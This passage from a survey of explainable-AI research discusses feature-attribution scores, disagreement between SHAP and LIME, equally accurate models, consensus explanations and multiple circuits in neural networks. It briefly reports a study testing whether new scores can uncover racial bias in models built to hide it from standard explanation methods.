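- The **weighted score** (Deegan–Packel index) also adds up those reasons, but a reason with *k* features counts as only 1/*k*.
- The **responsibility score** is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest minimal reason that contains the feature. It is zero if no reason contains the feature.

| Feature | Count score | Weighted score | Responsibility score |
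|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Purpose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The count score treats all four loan features alike, while the other two scores reflect that credit and bank are each enough alone for approval. The responsibility score is named after Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which gave all four features 1/3. The two measures differ here because the older one depends on how many features must change to overturn the approval. The smallest contrastive explanation containing each feature has three members, so the new formula also gives 1/3 when applied to contrastive explanations.

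The choice of score can also change which feature ranks first. In one of the mazes that Cuartas Granada and colleagues studied, an automaton rejects a path of thirteen moves, and the rejection has eight minimal reasons. The last move is a reason by itself. The other seven reasons are pairs of moves, and five of them include move 11. Move 11 has the highest count score (5, against 1 for the last move) and the highest weighted score (2.5 against 1), but the responsibility score ranks the last move first (1 against 0.5). Cuartas Granada and colleagues use the count score divided by the number of reasons, which they call unbiased. Once the list of reasons is complete, the search order doesn't affect this score, but it still ranks move 11 far above the last move, which is enough by itself to guarantee rejection.

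### What the axioms establish

Biradar and colleagues justify each score by listing properties that a good score should have, then proving that only that score has them all. All three scores satisfy two basic properties: irrelevant features get zero, which SHAP does not guarantee, and reordering the features doesn't change their scores.

The count and weighted scores are also monotonic. If every reason that contains a feature in one decision also appears in another decision, the feature's score in the second decision cannot be lower. The two sets of axioms differ only in the required total. The weighted scores must add up to the number of reasons (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3 in the loan example), so each reason contributes one point, split equally among its features. The count scores must add up to the combined size of all the reasons (4 in the loan example), so each reason contributes a full point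 to every feature it contains.

The responsibility score has a different set of axioms. A feature in a smaller reason must not score lower than one in a larger reason, and a feature that is a reason by itself must score 1. If several relevant features are merged into one column, that column must not score more than the features' combined score. Age and purpose each score 0.5. If the lender stored them in a single column, that column would be sufficient by itself and would score 1.

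These results show what someone accepts by choosing a score, but not which score is best. The required totals are particularly weak grounds for preferring a score, because the total for the count score does little more than restate how that score works. Someone who thinks each feature in a long reason should count as much as each feature in a short one will choose the count score, and the theorem gives her no reason to choose a different one.

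Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can satisfy monotonicity and the two basic properties and also always sum to 1. A sum of 1 would let each score be read as a share of the decision. For example, suppose one lender approves anyone with a good credit score, and another approves anyone with a good credit score or a good bank balance. An applicant has both. Under the first model, {credit} is the only reason, so credit must get a score of 1. Under the second, {credit} and {bank} are both reasons, so by symmetry each must get 1/2. But the reasons that contain credit are the same for both models, so monotonicity requires credit to have the same score in both.

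Cuartas Granada and colleagues divide the count score by the number of reasons. The divided score no longer satisfies monotonicity, and the scores still don't generally sum to 1. For the loan approval, they are 1/3 each, or 4/3 in total. But the divided score is easier to interpret, because a feature scores 1 exactly when it is necessary and above zero exactly when it is relevant.

### Finding race in models built to hide it

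Biradar and colleagues tested their scores on models that decide almost entirely by race but are built to hide this from LIME or SHAP. They trained the models on part of the COMPAS data, which covers 6,172 defendants. They then listed all minimal reasons for each person in the rest of the data and ranked the features by each score. The table gives the share of people for whom race ranked first.

| Model built to deceive | Attribution method | Count score | Weighted score | Responsibility score |
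|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| SHAP | 41.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 94.6% |

LIME never ranked race among the top three features. The researchers explain that when their own scores did not put race first for a person, the model had not used race in that person's decision. In a similar test on German credit data, LIME ranked gender second for everyone, while all three scores ranked it first for everyone.

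The responsibility score looks best in the table, but features can share a rank. In the LIME test, it also ranked each of two harmless features first for about 60% of people, compared with 16% for the count score. An auditor using the responsibility scores would often have seen race tied with an unrelated feature.

The comparison also doesn't measure how much the summary itself contributed. The scores use exact reasons, while LIME and SHAP rely on samples of the model's behaviour. The test did not include single minimal reasons as a third option, and race might have appeared in most of those too.

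### What a score leaves out

A score per feature does not show which features work together. Suppose an applicant meets four conditions, on her age, sex, credit score and loan purpose. One model approves her because age and sex together are enough, and so are credit and purpose together. Another approves her because age and credit together are enough, and so are sex and purpose together. In both models, each feature appears in one reason, which contains two features, so its count score is 1 and its other two scores are 0.5.

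If age and sex are protected, the first decision is unbiased because {credit, purpose} contains no protected feature. The second is biased because both of its reasons contain one, so changing the applicant's age and sex together could lead to a refusal. An auditor who received only the scores could not tell these decisions apart. She could conclude from the positive score for age that each model is biased for some applicant, but not whether this applicant's approval was biased. The complete reason would preserve the combinations of features she needs to determine that.

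A misclassified photograph in Shitole and colleagues' study shows the same loss for images. The network labelled a picture of a seashore "shopping cart" because a fence looked like one. With only the fence visible, the network's confidence in that label was 52%. Adding the fence's reflection in the water raised this to more than 83%, although the reflection was not enough by itself. A heatmap could mark both regions as important but would not show that the reflection mattered only together with the fence.

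### What people learn from several reasons

Shitole and colleagues designed a display called a **structured attention graph** to show such combinations. It starts with three image regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible, that are each enough for a confident classification. Below each region, the graph shows smaller versions with one square removed, then another, and the network's confidence in each. A branch ends when confidence falls below 40%. Building a graph took 38 seconds on average with the widest search, compared with about 4 seconds for Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method.

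The researchers then recruited 60 engineering students and divided them into three groups. One group saw the graphs, another saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, and the third saw heatmaps from I-GOS. Each question showed two versions of a photograph with different parts covered, and participants chose the version they thought the network would more confidently assign to the photograph's original class. None of these versions appeared in the graphs.

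| Explanation shown | Average correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 5, so the heatmaps hardly helped. The graphs also helped participants judge their own answers, since they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With the heatmaps, their confidence was about the same either way. Participants took longer to answer with the graphs. Shitole and colleagues plot the times without giving an average, and they think the better understanding justifies the extra time.

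Another 40 students used one of two reduced versions. One removed the highlighting of the parts of the graph relevant to each answer, and the other showed only the three starting regions. Both groups scored significantly lower than those with the full graph. The graph without highlighting still beat both heatmaps, but the researchers don't report that comparison for the three regions alone. The benefit may therefore come largely from showing how the network's confidence changes as parts disappear, which is close to what the questions asked. The study is good evidence for the graph as a whole but much weaker evidence for a plain list of reasons.

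Other research gives some support for showing more than one explanation. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites a study in which specialists understood a model's wrong predictions better after a fixed sequence of explanations than after one. The review *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) argues that several explanations help people learn complex concepts, and that people often cannot say in advance what they need to know. People shown several explanations can choose the most useful one, although they may simply choose the one they expected.

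*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) suggests that adding explanations does not reliably correct a misunderstanding. In interviews about a model that decided on applications for a higher credit card limit, the nine participants usually read each explanation correctly, but often invented an answer when they needed information it did not contain. Some looked at a curve showing how the model's output changed with one feature and treated its shape as evidence of how important that feature was. A dashboard with other types of explanation, or a chatbot that could provide them, did not reliably correct such mistakes.

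The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation cannot support their conclusion, explains why, and offers one that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Xuan and colleagues tested different types of explanation rather than several minimal reasons for one decision, but lists of reasons can lead to similar mistakes. A borrower might assume that she should change the feature with the highest count score, although doing so may not affect the decision. An auditor might take a list from an interrupted search for the complete family of reasons and conclude that age is irrelevant because it does not appear. Showing beside the list whether the search finished would help her avoid this mistake.

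## Disagreement between explanation methods and between equally accurate models

A complete list of minimal reasons, or a score computed from it, is exact for the model it explains. Most people instead use attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, which can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of conflict.

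| Source | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between methods | The explanation method | The model and the input |
| Explanation multiplicity | The run | The data, the task, the type of model, the method and the input |
| Model multiplicity | The trained model | The data and the task |

A run can include retraining the model, so the researchers use one random seed for training and another for explaining. Changing only the second seed shows how much the explanation varies while the model stays fixed.

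### Different methods on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the conflict between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

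The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement between explanations. Suppose one method ranks the loan features in the order credit, bank, age, with all three counting towards approval, and another ranks them credit, age, bank, with age counting against approval. How much these two explanations agree depends on which measure is used.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
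| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same relative order | 2/3 |

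Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 in these tests.

They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. The sample is small, but if professionals have no agreed rule, a lender can pick the method that gives the most convenient answer, just as it can pick the most convenient minimal reason.

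### Methods that measure different quantities

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. They consider a conflict informative only if both methods treat missing features the same way and use the same baseline, path from baseline to input, and distribution of altered inputs.

In one example, a model has a single feature *x* and outputs 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). At *x* = 1 the curve is almost flat, so a method that measures its slope there gives the feature a score of about 0.03. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope from a baseline of 0 to *x* = 1, gives about 0.99. Both scores are correct, but the first describes the effect of a small change to the present input, and the second describes the effect of the whole rise from 0.

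The choice of baseline affects the explanation even within one method. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a decision, the applicant's feature values replace the baseline values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when its value is replaced, taken over all possible orders. For the original loan approval, the Shapley values therefore depend on which applicant serves as the baseline.

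| Baseline applicant | Age | Purpose | Credit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, car loan, score 600, balance 10,000 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| 30, car loan, score 600, balance 10,000 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 18, car loan, score 600, balance 55,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are exact explanations of the same approval. With the first baseline, age changes the decision only if purpose comes first and age second, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. With the second, age never changes the decision, because the baseline applicant is also 30. With the third, the model already approves the baseline applicant, so no feature contributes anything.

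Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output of the model and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare how the methods treat missing features and which baselines they use.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks do not account for it.

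They also want studies to report these choices, along with random seeds and known weaknesses of the method.

Two exact methods can pass the first three checks and still disagree because they have different rules for dividing the credit between features. For a model with output *x*₁²*x*₂, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value of each feature is 1/2, because neither feature changes the output without the other. Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to the first feature and 1/3 to the second, because the output is more sensitive to *x*₁ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

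The argument therefore explains why methods disagree, but it doesn't show which quantity an overseer needs. Someone who wants to know whether a bankruptcy counted against a borrower has not chosen a baseline or a path, and may not know the answer depends on them.

### When a relevant feature scores zero

One way to check what an attribution score means is to compare it with the minimal reasons for the decision. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal reason, and irrelevant if it appears in none. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

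They replace the single baseline with an average. The value *v*(*S*) of a set of features *S* is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their actual values and every combination of the others is equally likely. For *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

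An irrelevant feature can get a non-zero score. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a good credit score or a good bank balance, and an applicant has only the good credit score. Her one minimal reason is {credit}, so her balance is irrelevant to the approval. The model approves three in four applicants on average, but only one in two of those with a poor balance. Considering her balance first therefore lowers the average output by 1/4, while considering it second changes nothing. Averaging the two changes gives her balance a score of −1/8.

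The opposite error matters more in an audit. Suppose a model looks only at income for applicants under 30 and only at the credit score for everyone else. It approves a 25-year-old with a good income and a good credit score. Her minimal reasons are {age, income} and {income, credit}, so age is relevant. If we treat each feature as a yes-or-no condition, the possible orders give these changes when age has its turn:

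| Features already revealed | Average before | Average after | Change | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| Income | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 | 1 |
| Credit | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1 |
| Income and credit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The changes cancel, so age scores exactly zero, while income scores 3/8 and credit 1/8. Yet the model would refuse a 25-year-old with a poor income and a good credit score, and approve the same person at 40. An auditor who saw these scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores age.

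*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) explains why such mismatches occur. Once *S* is sufficient for the decision, revealing another feature cannot change the average. Every non-zero contribution to a Shapley value therefore comes from a set that is not sufficient for the decision, whereas a minimal reason is a sufficient set.

Huang and Marques-Silva's own example has three yes-or-no features and four classes, numbered 0 to 3. When the first feature is on, the model always chooses class 1, so for the input (1, 0, 0) the only minimal reason is the first feature. Their formula gives the three features scores of −1/24, −1/6 and −7/24, so the only relevant feature has the smallest score in absolute size. Unlike the two lending examples, this one relies on averaging class numbers that may be only labels, which makes it less convincing. If we ask only whether the model chooses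 class 1, the first feature scores 1/2 and the others score zero.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the scores measure average effects. A poor bank balance makes approval less likely across all applicants, so a negative score is reasonable. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that irrelevant features never belong to a minimal set of changes that overturns a decision, so the scores mislead anyone who reads them as a guide to this particular outcome. Both points seem right, but the defence works better for the bank balance than for age, whose score is zero because two effects cancel. An auditor can't tell from that zero that age has any effect.

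Another reply keeps Shapley's formula but changes what it measures. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the errors entirely to the choice of *v*. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces *v* with a function inspired by the study of voting power, where *v*(*S*) is 1 if *S* is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature can then never lower the value. A feature that belongs to a minimal reason gets a positive score, because adding it to the rest of that reason raises the value from 0 to 1. A feature that belongs to none gets a score of zero, because it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

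With this replacement, the 25-year-old's age scores 1/6, her credit score 1/6 and her income 2/3. The irrelevant bank balance in the first example scores zero. However, computing these scores requires finding out which sets of features are sufficient. Like the other summary scores built from minimal reasons, they also do not show which features work together.

### Repeated runs of one method

The Shapley values above are exact, but exact values take too long to compute for most models. SHAP therefore fills in missing features with values from a background sample of the data, and the explanation can change depending on the sample.

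In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a classifier refuses Alice a loan. In one run of SHAP, the three most important features are the loan size, her existing credit lines and the loan duration. In a second run on the same model, they are her savings, her current account and her credit history. Alice would try to improve different things depending on which run she saw.

To see how common this is, the researchers tested five kinds of model on four tabular datasets. They used backgrounds of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials, and explained each decision five times, giving ten pairs of runs to compare. Some variation is inevitable, so they also simulated rankings by randomly perturbing a common order. They counted how often two runs differed by more than the lowest average difference in these simulations.

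For FT-Transformer, a neural network, the top three features exceeded this threshold in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The highest figure came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

Almost no pair of runs exceeded the corresponding threshold for overall distance between the scores. Small changes in the scores can reorder features with similar scores, so a developer who checks only the distance may call an explanation stable when an applicant would see a different list each time.

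Whether to stabilise the model or the explainer depended on the dataset. On the two smaller datasets, with fewer than 1,000 rows each, retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than drawing a new background sample. On the two larger ones, the background sample mattered more. Some confident decisions had explanations that varied as much as those of uncertain ones.

Replacing the random background with a few representative points found by clustering greatly reduced the variation between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the top three features then differed from those of a full-background explanation by more than the threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Explanations that vary little between runs can therefore still be poor approximations of the full-background explanation, although a clustered background also changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

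These percentages apply to small backgrounds and depend on how the researchers simulated random rankings. Larger backgrounds should help, and Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which stability improved as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. But explaining 9,000 decisions in one setting already took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the rankings vary.

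The number of samples or steps needed for a stable explanation also differs between models. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that some models needed up to twelve times as many as others. The default settings of a popular software library were too low for many of their models.

This kind of multiplicity is mostly a measurement problem. When two SHAP runs rank different features first, at least one ranking does not match the exact scores for the full data, unless those scores are tied. By contrast, the deletion algorithm can return {credit} for one feature order and {bank} for another, and both explanations are true.

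### Equally accurate models

Even exact explanations can differ if the model changes. The **Rashomon set** contains all models *h* of a given type with *L*(*h*) ≤ *ε*, where *L*(*h*) is the model's average error on the data and *ε* is a chosen limit. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

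Suppose that in a lender's records, each person's credit score and bank balance are either both good or both poor. A model that uses only the score and a model that uses only the balance will make identical decisions on these records, but the minimal reason for every decision is {credit} under the first model and {bank} under the second. Equally accurate networks may also process the same features through different internal circuits.

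Müller and colleagues measured how large such differences can be. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on news articles. Within each dataset, the networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The networks within 5% of the best accuracy gave almost indistinguishable outputs, but their explanations varied widely in most tests. Müller and colleagues conclude that an explanation of one model cannot be used to explain another, however similar their performance. A company that updates its model therefore has to explain past decisions with the old model and future decisions with the new one, even if accuracy has not changed.

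Their tolerance was fairly generous, so the networks may not have been equally good. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) found large differences between models whose accuracy was much closer. The models used the activity of 1,000 genes to tell tumours from normal tissue in public data from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They were logistic regressions, which add up weighted features, trained with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Bensmail trained one model at each of 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data, for a total of 10,000 models.

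Models with strong and weak penalties differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions and for weakly penalised models in none. For the gene CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. SHAP, which is deterministic for these models, showed the same dependence on the penalty as LIME, so sampling error cannot explain the pattern.

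Researchers in this field often train models with a range of penalties, average the explanations, and report the top genes as a biological finding. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this twice with the same divisions of the data, once with a range centred on strong penalties and once with a range centred on weak ones. HMGCS2 appeared in more than 80% of the reports from the first range and in none from the second. The models' average accuracy differed by 0.06 percentage points between the two ranges.

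The simulated researchers then set aside 25 genes that all the models tended to share and chose ten others for follow-up experiments. On average, only 2.4 of the ten were the same for the two ranges. The choice of range, a technical setting that readers rarely notice, would therefore change which genes received most of a researcher's laboratory budget.

Averaging also produced gene panels that did not explain any of the averaged models, even though each gene in a panel had support from at least one of them. In a separate simulation, 43 of 50 researchers reported a panel that covered both the genes typical of strong penalties and those typical of weak penalties more fully than any model they had averaged.

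Bensmail found a more extreme case by reconstructing a published method for predicting whether tumours resist radiation. Twenty models were each trained on a different sample of the same 915 tumours, and any two of them shared, on average, only about nine of their top 50 genes. The closest model's top 50 included 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged panel, and no gene in the panel was in the top 50 of all 20 models. To rule out the choice of patients as the cause, Bensmail explained different models on the same 40 patients, and the overlap was just as low. Explaining the same model on different patients gave nearly the same genes.

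Some sets of good models disagree less than this. Boosted decision trees trained on the tumour data with different random seeds gave nearly the same explanation each time. The regressions were also not quite equally accurate, as the strongly penalised ones were slightly but consistently more accurate than the weakly penalised ones. Many genes carry overlapping information, which may be why one gene could replace another in the models, although Bensmail's tests did not settle this.

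### Reporting only what good models agree on

An average hides disagreement between models, as the gene panels show. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) proposes reporting a statement about the features only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set.

One example uses five neural networks trained on artificial data with four features. The first two features are correlated and have interchangeable roles in the true formula, the third has a smaller effect, and the fourth has none. The networks are all accurate, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a quantity whose standard deviation is 4.91. For an input whose four features all have the same value, SHAP gives different scores for each network.

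The averaged model ranks the features *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄, with scores of 4.65, 3.90, 2.23 and −0.15. The consensus method first checks whether each feature's score has the same sign in all five networks. The first three features have positive scores in every network, but the sign for *x*₄ varies, so the method excludes it. The method then compares the remaining features in pairs.

| Statement | Networks that support it | Reported? |
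|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ matters more than *x*₃ | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| *x*₂ matters more than *x*₃ | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| *x*₂ matters more than *x*₁ | 4 of 5 | No |

The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some items unranked relative to each other. Both *x*₁ and *x*₂ rank above *x*₃, but neither ranks above the other. This is correct here because the true formula treats *x*₁ and *x*₂ alike. The average put *x*₂ first only because four of the five networks ranked it above *x*₁. The network that ranked them the other way had the second-lowest error of the five.

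Laberge and colleagues prove that every ranking in the consensus also holds in two earlier methods that average over models, provided the tolerance is wide enough to include those models. In that case, their method omits the claims on which good models differ but never contradicts the averages.

Five networks are a small sample of all the good models, so the researchers also developed ways to check the whole set for some types of model. For linear models, a formula gives the highest and lowest score a feature can have within the Rashomon set. The range is centered on the best model's score, and its width grows with the square root of the extra error allowed. For example, if the best model gives a feature a score of 6 and the range is 2 to 10, every good model gives the feature a positive score. Allowing four times as much extra error doubles the width, so the range becomes −2 to 14 and some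 good models give the feature a negative score.

The result therefore depends on the tolerance. In the example with five networks, a tolerance strict enough to exclude the network that disagrees would leave only the best one, and the method would return a complete ranking again. A very loose tolerance admits so many models that they agree on hardly any statements. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the number of statements on which all admitted models agree against the tolerance, and choosing a point where a slightly higher tolerance would not remove many more. The plot makes the choice visible, but different people could still choose different points.

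In a test on house prices, for one of the most expensive houses, overall quality mattered most in every good model. Three other features, including garage size, also mattered, but their order varied between models. For the cheapest house, the models differed even on whether having no garage lowered the price, so the explanation left out the garage.

An explanation that includes only what holds for every equally good model can mislead by omitting a feature. Suppose that of three equally good lending models, one uses only the credit score, one uses only the bank balance, and one uses both equally. No statement about either feature holds for all three, so the explanation is empty, although every model depends on at least one of the two features.

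### Explaining a model and explaining the world

An overseer who audits a deployed model needs to know why that model made its decisions, and a consensus among equally accurate models can hide this. Laberge and colleagues show how this could happen with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no previous offences and a COMPAS risk score of 6 with a 54-year-old white man with three previous offences and a score of 3. They did not have access to COMPAS, so they trained their own models to imitate its scores.

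In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. But when the researchers allowed 2% more error, some models gave race the opposite effect, so race dropped out of the consensus. Age stayed in the consensus, and every model ranked it most important. The researchers conclude that the gap can reasonably be explained without relying on the man's race, but they warn against treating this as a fact about COMPAS itself.

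That warning is essential in an audit. If a lender's model uses age to refuse an 18-year-old, the refusal depends on his age even if an equally accurate model ignores age. A lender could even use a consensus to remove a protected feature from its explanations without changing any decisions. The other model is still useful evidence for the applicant, because it suggests that the lender could have stopped using age without losing accuracy.

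A scientist who wants to know which genes distinguish tumours from normal tissue has no special interest in one regression with one penalty. If a gene appears only at that penalty, this is weak evidence that it distinguishes the tissues, even if the explanation of that regression is exact. The evidence is stronger when good models agree, but models trained on the same data can share the same mistake. For example, many skin cancer classifiers could all learn to rely on the rulers in dermatologists' photos.

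A feature can matter in the world even when models disagree about it. Bensmail looked for independent studies of the genes that distinguished strongly penalised models from weakly penalised ones. For six of these genes, protein-level studies consistently found the same direction as the tumour data. Five of the six came from the strongly penalised models and one from the weakly penalised ones, so a strict consensus could leave out real tumour markers from both groups.

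## Several circuits for the same behaviour

An overseer may want to know which parts of a network produce a behaviour, as well as which input features matter. A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A **circuit** is a set of these components that is enough to reproduce one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Just as a decision can have several sufficient sets of features, a behaviour can have several circuits, even if none of them contains an unnecessary component.

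To test a circuit, researchers replace the outputs of every component outside it and run the network. The replacements may be zeros, averages, or the outputs those components produce on a different prompt. As with input features, the result can depend on which replacement they choose.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. Its toy network has two yes-or-no inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. Component 1 copies *x*₂, components 2 and 3 copy *x*₁, components 4 and 5 are on when exactly one input is on, and component 6 is always off. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components are on. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do 4 and 5, so the output always equals *x*₂. Removing a component means switching it off.

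| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides reproducing the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {1, 2, 3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {2, 4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists | {1} |

Subset-minimal circuits correspond to minimal reasons, and cardinally minimal circuits to smallest reasons. The toy network has five subset-minimal circuits. One is component 1 alone, and the other four each pair component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5.

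For input features that can take any permitted value, every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal. Switching components off is more like using a fixed baseline, where adding to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Component 1 is a circuit, but components 1 and 2 together are not, because they output 1 when only *x*₁ is on. The deletion algorithm can therefore stop too early. Starting from all six components, it can drop only component 6, whatever order it uses, so it returns five components even though component 1 alone is a circuit.

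Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test avoids this problem. The circuit must match the network for all values of the other components that inputs in a given region can produce. A circuit that passes this test still passes when a component is added, and the deletion algorithm returns a subset-minimal circuit. The proof assumes that the network can produce any mixture of values from different inputs, which is a strong requirement for a real network.

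They also used a verifier to guarantee that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a small region. The usual method only tests sample inputs, and across four image datasets, just 10% to 47% of the circuits it found stayed close throughout the region. All the verified circuits did, and they had at most about three more components on average. Finding a verified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual method. The guarantee covers small image networks and small changes to the input, and it does not rule out other circuits that would pass the same test.

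### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

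They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activity equals the number of its two inputs that are on. The neuron computes OR if activity above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the threshold is 1.5. Either reading is acceptable if the rest of the circuit fits it. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

Starting from the algorithm did not give a unique answer either. The researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

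Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

The 85 circuits are all the ones that work, including any that contain smaller working circuits. The loan approval has thirteen sufficient sets but only three minimal reasons, and the XOR network may likewise have far fewer than 85 minimal circuits. The second problem would remain, because a single circuit can have hundreds of interpretations.

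Méloux and colleagues think researchers could either accept several explanations, as long as each helps people predict or control the network, or add criteria for a valid explanation. They doubt that preferring the sparsest circuit is enough, since doing so did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, or testing it against several criteria together.

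Someone who only wants to predict the network can accept several explanations. This is riskier for someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because the network may have another circuit for it that she does not know about. She would have to disrupt every such circuit, just as overturning the loan approval means removing every ground for it.

### Different circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. After finding one circuit, which is a set of connections between the model's components, they searched for another while penalising reuse of the first circuit's connections.

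Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, had only 96 in common, though both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Across twenty circuits, only 11 connections appeared in every one. ACDC, a standard tool that removes connections one at a time, also returned different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it went through the attention heads.

Chen and colleagues conclude that one task can have many distinct mechanisms, but the few connections they share are disproportionately important. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, and twenty random sets would almost certainly share none. The 11 shared connections alone gave more than 90% correct answers, and three of them gave 87%. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. They succeeded only when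 they split the task by the order of the two names and searched for a separate circuit for each half.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The twenty circuits may therefore be less independent than their small overlap implies.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that different circuits can perform the same computation. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that requires copying a word fragment from earlier in the text. The circuits for common and rare fragments contained different connections, but connections found only for one frequency range also helped with the others. A core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check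 that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them.

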